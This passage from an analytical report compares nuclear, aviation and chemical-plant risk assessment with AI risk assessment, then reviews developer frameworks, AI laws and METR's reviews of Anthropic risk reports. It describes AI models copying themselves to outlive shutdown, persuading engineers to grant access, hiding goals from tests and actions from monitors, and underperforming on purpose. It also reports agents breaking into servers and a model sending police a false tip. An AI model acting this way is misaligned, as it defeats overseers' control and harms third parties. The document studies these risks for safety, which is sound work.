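The NRC did not define an acceptable level of risk until 1986. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a defence of the method by NRC staff, explains that an average person's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident at a nearby plant should be no more than 0.1% of Americans' general risk of prompt death. The Reactor Safety Study put the yearly chance of dying in any kind of accident at 1 in 1,600, which would make the limit about 1 in 1.6 million a year. The NRC has a similar 0.1% limit for cancer.

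Because these risks take a lot of work to calculate, the NRC often uses the frequency of core damage as a stand-in. Its goal is less than one instance of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). Approval also depends on safety margins, layers of protection and compliance with other rules. The NRC maintains its own risk models of all operating American reactors, so it does not have to rely on the operators' models.

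If an operator wants to change how it runs a plant, it can calculate the frequency of core damage with and without the change. The NRC treats an increase of less than one in a million per reactor-year as small. Siu and colleagues consider the difference between the two frequencies less sensitive to error than either frequency alone, because both calculations use the same model and many of its errors cancel out.

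Recent estimates of the chance of core damage at 61 American reactors average about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. This matches the 1975 figure largely by coincidence, because the newer estimates include fires, floods and earthquakes, which the earlier study left out of its totals. American water-cooled reactors have had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 17%, so the record is compatible with the estimate but does not confirm it. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one accident every 200 years on average, so nobody can check the figure within a working lifetime.

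Raju counts eight core-damage accidents worldwide in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Three happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. A rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years would have produced fewer than one accident. Manufacturers' estimates for newer designs are lower still. The estimate for Westinghouse's AP1000 is about one per 2 million reactor-years, and if that rate had applied to every reactor, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.008. Raju concludes that the record rules out such estimates, even if safety has improved greatly over time and differs between regions. He adds that the industry's position in liability debates shows that it does not trust these figures itself.

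Siu and colleagues object that counting accidents this way treats all reactors as alike, although designs, sites and rules differ between countries and have changed over time. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the world average to an American plant today, and it also weakens Raju's case against the AP1000, since no AP1000 was operating in 2012. However, Westinghouse's figure implies a reactor about 1,000 times safer than the historical average, and the main evidence for this is the kind of analysis whose reliability is disputed.

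Fukushima shows how such an analysis can go wrong. Raju notes that the plant had 13 backup diesel generators. A single tsunami disabled 12 of them. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. According to the US National Academies, Japanese assessments had covered only events that began inside the plant, so even a perfect calculation would have left out the tsunami.

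### One in a billion flight hours

Rules for large airliners in the United States and Europe set stricter limits on failures with worse effects. The strictest limit applies to catastrophic failure conditions, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. Each must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one. The manufacturer has to show this before the regulator certifies the design. It cannot do so with test flights, because one aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to reach a billion hours.

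Regulators derived the limit on catastrophic failures in airliners from past accidents. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of these. A new design was supposed to do no worse, so all its system failures together could cause at most one such accident in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so each could occur at most once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could derive a limit for AGI this way, because there is no accident rate to start from.

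Manufacturers meet the limit mainly by having backups. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if even one failure in 1,000 disables both computers, they fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. Engineers therefore give backups separate wiring and power supplies, and sometimes different processors. Two copies of the same AI model would be poor backups for each other, since an input that causes one to fail will probably cause the other to fail too.

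Aviation regulators require developers of software, the part of an aircraft most like AI, to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to tests that check it. The procedures are stricter where a fault could do more harm, and regulators do not accept a failure probability instead. Tracing requirements to code would be difficult for the hospital's supply AI, because a neural network has no particular lines of code that carry out a requirement such as keeping enough blood in stock.

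Touzet and colleagues describe how the aviation industry recognised that people, procedures and technology could combine to cause an accident even when a certified aircraft met every design rule. Since 2013, an international standard has required safety management systems, in which organisations keep looking for hazards and judging their likelihood and severity after an aircraft enters service.

### Chemical plants and the management of change

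Chemical companies rely heavily on hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs), in which a team uses guidewords to look for possible departures from a plant's intended design. Jackson and colleagues note that the process industries made such methods part of regulatory practice. A company may do a rough study while the plant is still a concept, a full HAZOP once engineers have drawn every pipe and valve, and another review before start-up. Design changes cost less after an early study, but only the later studies have enough detail to reveal a badly placed valve.

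Under American rules, HAZOP is one of several methods a company may use to analyze the hazards of processes that involve highly hazardous chemicals. The team must include an employee who knows the process. The company must resolve the team's findings, record how it did so, and update the analysis at least every five years. It must also review any change before making it, unless the change only replaces a part with an equivalent one.

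The 1974 accident at Flixborough, England, shows why changes to a plant need a review. Workers had removed a cracked reactor vessel and connected those on either side with a temporary pipe, which no qualified engineer had designed properly. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. An assessment of the original plant could not have found the fault, because the pipe was added later.

A hospital could adopt the same rule for its supply AI and hold a new HAZOP whenever the AI gained a tool, a permission or a new version of its model. Deciding which changes are small enough to skip would be harder than at a chemical plant, where an engineer can check that a new valve has the same size, material and pressure rating as the old one. The hospital cannot tell from a model's specification whether an update will behave as the previous version did, so it would have to hold a HAZOP for almost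 every update.

If a HAZOP shows that a plant needs an automatic shut-off, the company has to decide how reliable the shut-off must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of reliability. Suppose pressure in a vessel would reach a dangerous level once in ten years without a shut-off. A shut-off that fails once in 1,000 attempts would reduce this to once in 10,000 years, as long as the fault raising the pressure does not also disable the shut-off.

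### Fixed requirements and probabilities

Under a fixed requirement, which engineers call deterministic, a system must be able to survive a specified accident, however unlikely that accident is. In nuclear power, one such accident is a sudden loss of coolant. The operator has to show that emergency cooling would prevent core damage even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. Engineers calculate the outcome using pessimistic assumptions, and the plant passes only if the result stays within a limit, such as a maximum fuel temperature.

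A probabilistic assessment of the same plant covers how often pipes of each size break, how often pumps fail, and what operators might do. It is meant to be realistic rather than pessimistic, and it includes thousands of sequences of events, some of them minor faults that become dangerous only in combination. Somebody then has to judge the resulting frequencies.

The hospital could use both approaches. A fixed requirement might be that the operating theatre must have enough blood for a major emergency even if the AI stops working on the day its largest supplier misses a delivery. The hospital can test this in a drill by switching the AI off and counting the bags. A probabilistic limit might be that the theatre runs out less than once in 100 years. In the fault tree above, the chance of running out was 14.4% a year, well above this limit. The drill would not reveal that figure, because it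 doesn't check whether the bags are usable or whether someone would notice the missed delivery.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines tests against prescribed scenarios with estimates of likelihood. Airliners must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, and airlines rank other hazards by likelihood and severity. Banks estimate the probability of large losses, and supervisors test whether the banks would survive a specified recession.

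The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies most on fixed requirements. It certifies that a hull will keep water out only on evidence that somebody can verify, such as tests of the steel. It doesn't accept probabilistic assessments because nobody can verify them. Submarine engineers do use probabilities to study technologies without a track record, such as lithium-ion batteries, and change designs in response. AI developers could likewise use risk estimates to improve a system without treating them as proof that it is safe.

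Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well. The main fixed element that Touzet and colleagues cite is a score for the severity of a software flaw, which mostly leaves out how likely an attack is. The score may be useful, but it does not guarantee security. Cybersecurity is also the most like AI of the five fields, because its technology changes quickly and attackers adapt to each defence. The comparison therefore supports combining the two approaches, but gives little reason to expect fixed guarantees for AI.

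### What the methods take for granted

The three industries' assessments rely on conditions that engineers there seldom have to discuss. The table shows how far each holds for frontier AI and for an AGI that exists only as a description:

| Condition | Frontier AI | Imagined AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A known design | Partly. Developers know how they built and trained the model, but can explain little of how it reaches a decision | No. Analysts have to invent the design |
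| A bounded purpose | No for a general-purpose model. Partly for a product that limits what the model can do | No in general. Analysts can impose a purpose, such as running the roads |
| Failure data for parts | Yes for servers and networks. No for the model, which has no separate parts to test | No |
| Slow change | No. Developers replace models within months, and customers add new tools | Probably not, especially if the AGI can improve itself |
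| An independent regulator | Partly. Powers and access to models vary by country | Unknown, but governments could set one up in advance |
| An agreed level of tolerable risk | No. There is no generally accepted limit | No, but people could agree on one in advance |

The lack of failure data is probably the biggest obstacle to calculating a probability of harm from AI. The NRC's studies of nuclear components found that the failure rates used in risk assessments were generally consistent with operating experience. Pumps are similar enough that records from many plants can help analysts estimate how often any one of them will fail. A language model has test scores, but these measure its performance on particular tasks and may not hold for the next version.

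Rapid change is also why, according to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks. A nuclear operator can refine the risk assessment of one plant for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model before outsiders finish reviewing it.

Governments can appoint a regulator and set a limit on risk without understanding neural networks. The American nuclear industry operated for years before it had either in its present form. Until 1975, the body that regulated reactors also promoted them, and the numerical safety goals came in 1986. AI assessment can therefore start before governments take these steps, but until they do, developers will have to judge for themselves whether the results are acceptable.

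### Whether the methods are worth borrowing

Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study but argue that its approach has limited use for frontier AI, because nobody can specify in advance how a general-purpose system will fail. The unprecedented categories of risk in the Sunshine Coast team's combat-aircraft study also support this argument. On this view, people would put too much trust in a figure such as "one in a million per year" for AI, because they associate such figures with industries that have records of parts and accidents.

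The history of nuclear power makes this worry more serious. Rasmussen's team understated its uncertainty even though it had failure data and well-understood physics. The Japanese assessments had better methods and decades more experience, but left out tsunamis. An assessment of AGI would have less evidence and experience to draw on than either.

Defenders of borrowing the methods can point out that nuclear assessment also began with few accidents to learn from. Siu and colleagues argue that the assessments were useful because they found weak points. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause. Later assessments showed the danger of a complete loss of alternating-current power, and in 1988 the NRC began to require plants to withstand one for a set time. The NRC also relaxed some rules on controlling explosive gases after assessments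 showed that the controls would not help in the most important accidents. None of these improvements required an accurate estimate of the total risk.

This is a strong defence of the method, but the comparison with AI is incomplete. The Reactor Safety Study could use records of pumps and valves even though there were no meltdowns to count. A large release would also have to begin with melted fuel, whereas harms from AI have no such common starting point. The supply AI could cause harm through a payment, an order, a persuasive email or a robot cart, and a more general system would have many more ways to do so.

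Like HAZOP, these methods are therefore most likely to find weak points around an AI system, such as two safeguards that depend on the same data. Assessing the neural network itself will depend mostly on judgement and tests.

Von Hippel's doubt suggests a limit on what anyone should claim from those tests. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a dangerous failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

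$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Supporting a claim of one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the system must not be able to recognise that they are tests. Aviation engineers avoid running that many tests by combining the failure rates of independent parts, which is not yet possible inside a neural network.

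### The case for provably safe designs

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs fixed guarantees as well as probabilities. They believe some harms would be so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove their systems cannot cause them. In principle, this would bring AI into line with other industries, which set fixed requirements for their worst accidents.

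Current systems cannot offer such guarantees, because nobody has a blueprint of a trained network's logic like the ones engineers have for reactors. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons why this undermines fixed requirements. A general-purpose system can do so many things, some of them unexpected, that engineers cannot list every accident it must survive. It may also find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can directly test whether it would cause a catastrophe such as loss of control.

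They therefore call for urgent research into designs whose safety properties people could verify mathematically. Research into how existing networks work might also make some of their properties verifiable. Touzet and colleagues suspect that developers will need fixed guarantees around the time probabilistic models become less reliable. A system able to cause the worst harms may also be able to complete every task in the available tests, or to perform badly on purpose.

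Demanding zero probability of serious harm is stricter than the engineering practice cited to support it. Aviation permits catastrophic failures at a very low rate, and a nuclear plant's fixed requirements protect it only against a listed set of accidents. A mathematical proof is also limited, because it shows only that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Someone still has to express "do no serious harm" as a property that a computer can check, and the assumptions have to hold outside the computer. For example, a proof that Fukushima's cooling system would work might have assumed working generators, which the tsunami disabled.

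Narrower guarantees are more realistic. The hospital could put a small conventional program between the supply AI and the bank. Without needing to understand the neural network, engineers could prove that this program never approves a payment above $10,000 without a code from the supply manager. The guarantee would cover only payments that pass through the program, and it would not stop the AI from persuading the manager to enter the code.

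## Turning findings into safeguards and decisions

A program that blocks large payments deals with only one of the supply AI's hazards, and a full assessment could list hundreds. Someone then has to choose safeguards, decide who is responsible for each, and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

### Safeguards on developers, inside the AGI and around it

The Sunshine Coast team groups safeguards by where they act. UniSC describes safeguards that make developers build safe systems, safeguards inside the AGI, such as "common sense", morals and decision rules, and safeguards in the wider system, such as regulation, codes of practice and monitoring. A single hazard can call for all of them. For the rush for antibiotics, they might look like this:

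| Where it acts | Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer | The vendor must simulate hundreds of copies buying from the same suppliers before it sells the AI | The simulation leaves out a rival vendor's product |
| Inside the AGI | The AI may not order more than a month's supply | It places several smaller orders |
| In the wider system | A regional authority keeps a reserve and can ration sales | The authority hears about the rush too late |

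Engineers can write and test an order limit, but nobody knows how to fully specify morals or common sense, or how to check that a neural network has them. Listing them as safeguards therefore mostly restates the problem of misalignment.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for writers of safety standards, recommends that designers first remove the hazard, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. By that ranking, taking away the supply AI's power to sign contracts is better than sending the manager an alert, which she may ignore. But removing that power would make the AI less useful to the hospital, and such a loss is often the main obstacle.

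Safeguards can also depend on one another. The road study concluded that MILTON's controllers must be able to see its plans. That safeguard achieves little unless a developer builds the display, MILTON reports its plans accurately, and the law gives the controllers the authority to step in.

### What ten human-factors researchers recommended

In 2023 ten human-factors researchers, including Salmon, McLean and Read from the Sunshine Coast team, separately described the main risks of AGI, the ideas from their field that mattered most, and how the field could help. They most often recommended working with AGI developers, applying human factors throughout an AGI's life cycle, and publishing where computer scientists would read the results.

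McLean wanted minimum and maximum priorities for each of an AGI's goals, so that a system running the roads could not abandon safety for efficiency. Stanton recommended introducing AGI step by step, with contingency plans and a way to undo each change. Carden, of the regulator WorkSafe Victoria, objected that the developers leading the work on safeguards also stand to profit from AGI.

Others doubted that familiar safeguards would be enough. Baber, of the University of Birmingham, argued that people cannot reduce their values to numbers for a machine to maximise, and that trying could start an arms race between the goals people write and the ones the AGI adopts. Read thought people probably could not control a superintelligent AGI through screens and switches, so she wanted governments and other institutions to adapt along with the technology. Hancock, of the University of Central Florida,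 thought companies adopt human-centred design only when it helps profits, and that professional standards spread far too slowly to affect AGI.

In their joint summary, the ten reported a "clear consensus" that AGI could seriously threaten human health and wellbeing. They agreed less in their individual answers. Cooke, of Arizona State University, did not believe AGI was possible and recommended building narrow systems that each do one job. Cummings, of George Mason University, was far more worried about people trusting existing AI too much. Cooke's proposal would also work as a safeguard for people who think AGI is possible, because it follows Guide 51's advice to remove a hazard instead of containing it.

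### Bow tie diagrams

A bow tie diagram shows which safeguards prevent an unwanted event and which limit the damage afterwards. Koessler and Schuett apply it to an AI model that copies itself during or just after training. The copying goes in the middle and its causes go on the left: the model has access to training software or spare hardware, or persuades someone to give it access. Preventive safeguards go between the causes and the copying. They include disconnecting the computers from outside networks and requiring several people to authorise access.

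The consequences are on the right. Copies may survive when people shut down the original, and people may not know whether they have found every copy, or may not notice the copies. Safeguards such as software that searches for copies and an incident response plan sit between the knot and these consequences to limit the damage.

The layout makes some gaps easy to see. A developer with five safeguards on the left and none on the right is relying on the event never happening. More detailed versions also show what could weaken each safeguard. For example, if two engineers must authorise access, the model might persuade both of them. The developer could respond by having someone outside the project review their approvals.

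Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with bow ties and using STPA for more complicated problems. They warn that a bow tie leaves out interactions between causes, consequences and safeguards, and often only records what people already know. For example, separate lines on the diagram make the safeguards look independent, but if the software that searches for copies uses the model that made them, it may miss them for the same reason the model made them. The finished diagram would also be useful to an attacker, so some have to stay secret.

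The right side of a bowtie diagram, which shows measures for limiting harm after the central event, is least useful for the worst scenarios. If people permanently lose control of an AGI, no emergency plan can restore that control. Nearly all the protection against such scenarios has to come from measures that act before the central event.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

A bow tie shows what protects against one event. To prioritize among events, companies commonly use a risk matrix, a grid with levels of severity along one side and levels of likelihood along the other. Each cell has a priority, and the company may decide in advance that it will always treat risks in the highest-priority cells. The grid makes risks easy to compare, but Koessler and Schuett describe several ways the results can mislead.

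The levels hide differences within each cell. Suppose a hospital counts any yearly probability of 10% or more as "high" and puts all accidents that kill 10 to 99 people in one severity level. An oxygen failure with an 11% chance of killing 10 people then gets a higher priority than a contaminated drug with a 9% chance of killing 99, even though the expected deaths are 1.1 for the oxygen failure and 8.9 for the drug.

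Finer levels reduce this problem, but AI risks often require broad ones. With the levels that Wisakanto and colleagues use, two scenarios that each kill between 700 and 40,000 people could fall in the same cell even though their expected death tolls differ by a factor of more than 500.

The ratings also depend on how finely people divide the risks. A hospital might put the chance that the AI orders the wrong drug at 12%, which is rated "high". If the team lists three drugs separately, at about 4% each, each is rated "low", although the AI hasn't changed. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise describing every risk in similar detail. They add that priorities are only ranks, so two risks at the lowest priority don't add up to one at the next.

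When nobody can estimate likelihood for a risk matrix, one suggestion is to use vulnerability instead, which depends mainly on how good the existing safeguards are. This suits AGI better, because a hospital can test whether its manager can switch the AI off without knowing how often she will need to. But such a matrix gives a probable threat and a far-fetched one the same priority if the defences against both are equally weak.

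### How developers use capability thresholds

AI developers' frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has committed to apply stronger safeguards. The developer works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, describes the ability the model would need, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, or the tests can't rule that out, the developer is supposed to have the safeguards ready before release.

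Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Anthropic, now on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, has recently changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

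Developers also test how models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which people try to provoke misbehaviour. The fixed tests are the easiest to repeat, but their results may not carry over to real use.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company is trying to prepare for abilities that it expects but has not yet built. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and mainly addresses the first two. Shah and colleagues assume that progress will be roughly continuous, without large, sudden jumps in ability. If so, developers can foresee the next abilities well enough to prepare for them, and leave more distant ones until later.

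The plan for preventing misuse is to test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use them and protect them from theft. To prevent misalignment, developers try to train the model to have the right goals, with AI helping people judge work they could not check alone. They also monitor and restrict the model as if that training had failed.

Planning for failed training is the most valuable part of this approach, because the monitoring can still work if the model has the wrong goals. The plan is weaker if the assumption of continuity is wrong, since developers might then build a model with a dangerous ability before the safeguards for it are ready. The plan also largely leaves out structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. The rush for antibiotics is a structural risk, because no copy of the supply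 AI is misaligned and nobody is misusing it.

### Ability is not the same as risk

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, but harm also depends on who and how many people can use it, and on what protects their targets. Suppose a model just below a cybercrime threshold adds $1,000 to the damage each criminal does in a year, and 10,000 criminals can download it. A model far above the threshold adds $100,000 per criminal, but strict checks limit access to ten criminals. The weaker model causes $10 million of extra harm a year and the stronger one causes $1 million, but only the stronger one triggers extra safeguards.

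If a developer uses rivals' models as the baseline and asks only how much danger its own model adds, every release may look acceptable while the total danger keeps rising. For example, if each new model raises expected harm by 10% over the best existing one, expected harm will be 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

OpenAI's framework partly avoids this by comparing the help a model gives in creating biological threats with the help available from 2021 tools. But it also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Outsiders would still have to rely largely on OpenAI's judgement of that risk.

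Comparing a model with its rivals is reasonable when a company is deciding whether to pause alone, because the company needs to know how much safer the world would be without its model. The difference may be tiny if others sell something similar. A government that could restrain all the companies needs to know the total risk from their models. A developer could publish both figures, and should also consider how its release will affect other companies. Koessler and Schuett report that before OpenAI launched GPT-4, forecasters predicted that a delay would make competition less intense, an effect that a test of the model's abilities could not have measured.

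Developers have a good practical case for using thresholds. They can test a model's abilities before release, but harm appears only afterwards. Estimates of harm can also differ enormously, as they did between the human experts and the language model in SaferAI's ransomware study. A threshold gives engineers a definite target and lets them prepare a safeguard before people agree on how likely a disaster is.

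*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which a company first states how much risk is too much, for instance a limit on the chance that criminals use its model to cause a given amount of damage. It would use that limit to set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on those thresholds because it can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. Outsiders would at least have a reason for each threshold that they could dispute.

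Even a well-chosen threshold is useful only if the developer acts on it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandons unilateral commitments. Anthropic had previously promised to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility and argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

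His argument is strongest if rivals would carry on anyway, with less care. But a company's promise provides little assurance if the company can drop it when keeping it becomes expensive, because acting on a dangerous result is most likely to be expensive when the model is most valuable.

### What the law requires

Developers no longer set all of these rules themselves. The main legal requirements at the end of 2026 are in the European Union's AI Act and two American state laws. The European Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

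| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
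| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Measure 3.3 of the European Code requires signatories to model each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art, building on scenarios they developed earlier. The risks must include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories then estimate how probable and severe the harm is, and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

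The Code leaves much of that judgement to the companies. Each signatory sets its own risk levels and must define them in terms of capabilities, though it may add other measures, such as estimates of harm. European law therefore requires risk modelling but allows a company to base its final decision on a capability threshold. Jackson and colleagues point out that regulators in Europe and California ask for risk assessments but leave most of the method undefined.

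SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

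This definition is clear enough to enforce, but it excludes many of the harms that the methods described above can find. The rush for antibiotics would probably not count even if hundreds of patients died, because the supply AI would be buying drugs legally and under its users' control. Thousands of small ransomware attacks might do billions of dollars of damage without any single attack reaching the limit. A company that assessed only what SB 53 calls catastrophic could miss both kinds of harm.

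New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Both states now mainly require developers to explain what they do and report what goes wrong, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by describing it honestly.

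The state laws may not last in their present form. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of them.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Some developers now publish arguments that resemble safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It requires the developer to give positive reasons for believing the system is safe, whereas a capability threshold usually lets the developer proceed until a test reveals danger.

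Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early argument of this kind in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, also notes that Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to detect dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap when it wrote its previous report. Any bow tie diagram drawn during those months would have included a safeguard that was not fully working.

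The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is both general and unknown.

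That weaker wording is appropriate because the claims depend on one another. If, for illustration, there were a 5% chance of unknown general misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it, the chance of both would be 2%. But a model that can hide its goals from Anthropic's tests may also be good at hiding its actions from Anthropic's monitors. If the safeguards would fail 90% of the time against such a model, the chance of both would rise to 4.5%.

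Anthropic lists several limitations of its argument. Models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may have found real mistakes, but because it is Anthropic's own model, its approval is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's models are misaligned.

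Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the public version already gave some cause for concern, since it disclosed that, in one case, unrestricted agents with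 access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because an argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe stops holding as models improve. Evidence about goals or safeguards then has to replace it, and METR found those parts inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best tests of automated R&D ability had also stopped being informative, because the models scored near the top.

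METR's misalignment review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the underlying evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, which a nuclear operator does not have over its regulator. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

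Greater access does not solve the problem for the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

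Reviews can still improve a report. After METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published its original and updated reviews together, which let readers see how its assessment had changed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled on a way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. METR's review supports her point. Its reviewers could accept the word "low" while rejecting much of the argument for it, partly because nobody had agreed how much evidence "low" requires.

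### Before training, during internal use and before release

A review just before release comes too late for some hazards. The model in the bow tie example copies itself during training, so the developer would need safeguards in place before training starts. Koessler and Schuett recommend an assessment before each stage, including small trial runs, the main training run, later adjustments to the model, and testing. They cite a survey of 51 experts, which found that by 2023 almost none disagreed with assessing models before training. The survey does not show that the experts agreed on a method.

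Nobody can test a model before it exists, so Koessler and Schuett suggest giving forecasters the planned data, computing power and training methods, along with the dangerous abilities of similar models, and asking which abilities are likely to appear. The developer could then use the forecasts to change the training plan or add safeguards. This approach should work better for gradual improvements than for abilities that no earlier model has shown.

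Developers and lawmakers have since turned to the period between training and release, when a developer's staff may already be using the model for important work. Anthropic's risk report covers unreleased models and describes a review conducted before staff use a new model widely. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Calvin complains that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains no binding rules on internal deployment.

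For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluator METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) described regular assessments of a whole company as more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. A company-wide assessment can include unreleased models and the permissions that staff have given them. It can still miss a dangerous change between assessments, so companies also need checks at each stage of development.

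Findings can also affect training already under way. Cotra notes that after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety. An assessment before training could set the conditions for a similar decision by specifying which test results or monitoring failures would stop the run and who would have authority to restart it.

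## How well harms have been foreseen

Developers can prepare a safeguard only if someone has foreseen the danger. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and a model at Anthropic sent the police a false tip about a murder. Researchers had been publishing warnings about AI for decades, so readers can compare those warnings with what happened.

### What counts as a successful prediction

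A prediction counts as a success only if it is dated, was made before the event and is specific enough to be proved wrong. "Unsafe goals", one of the six categories in the Sunshine Coast team's 2021 review, came early enough but is so broad that almost any harm an AI does will fit it. If an AI that manages a hospital's supplies hoards antibiotics, the category fits because the AI's goal of preventing shortages was unsafe. The category also fits if the AI buys too little blood, because its goal of keeping costs down was unsafe.

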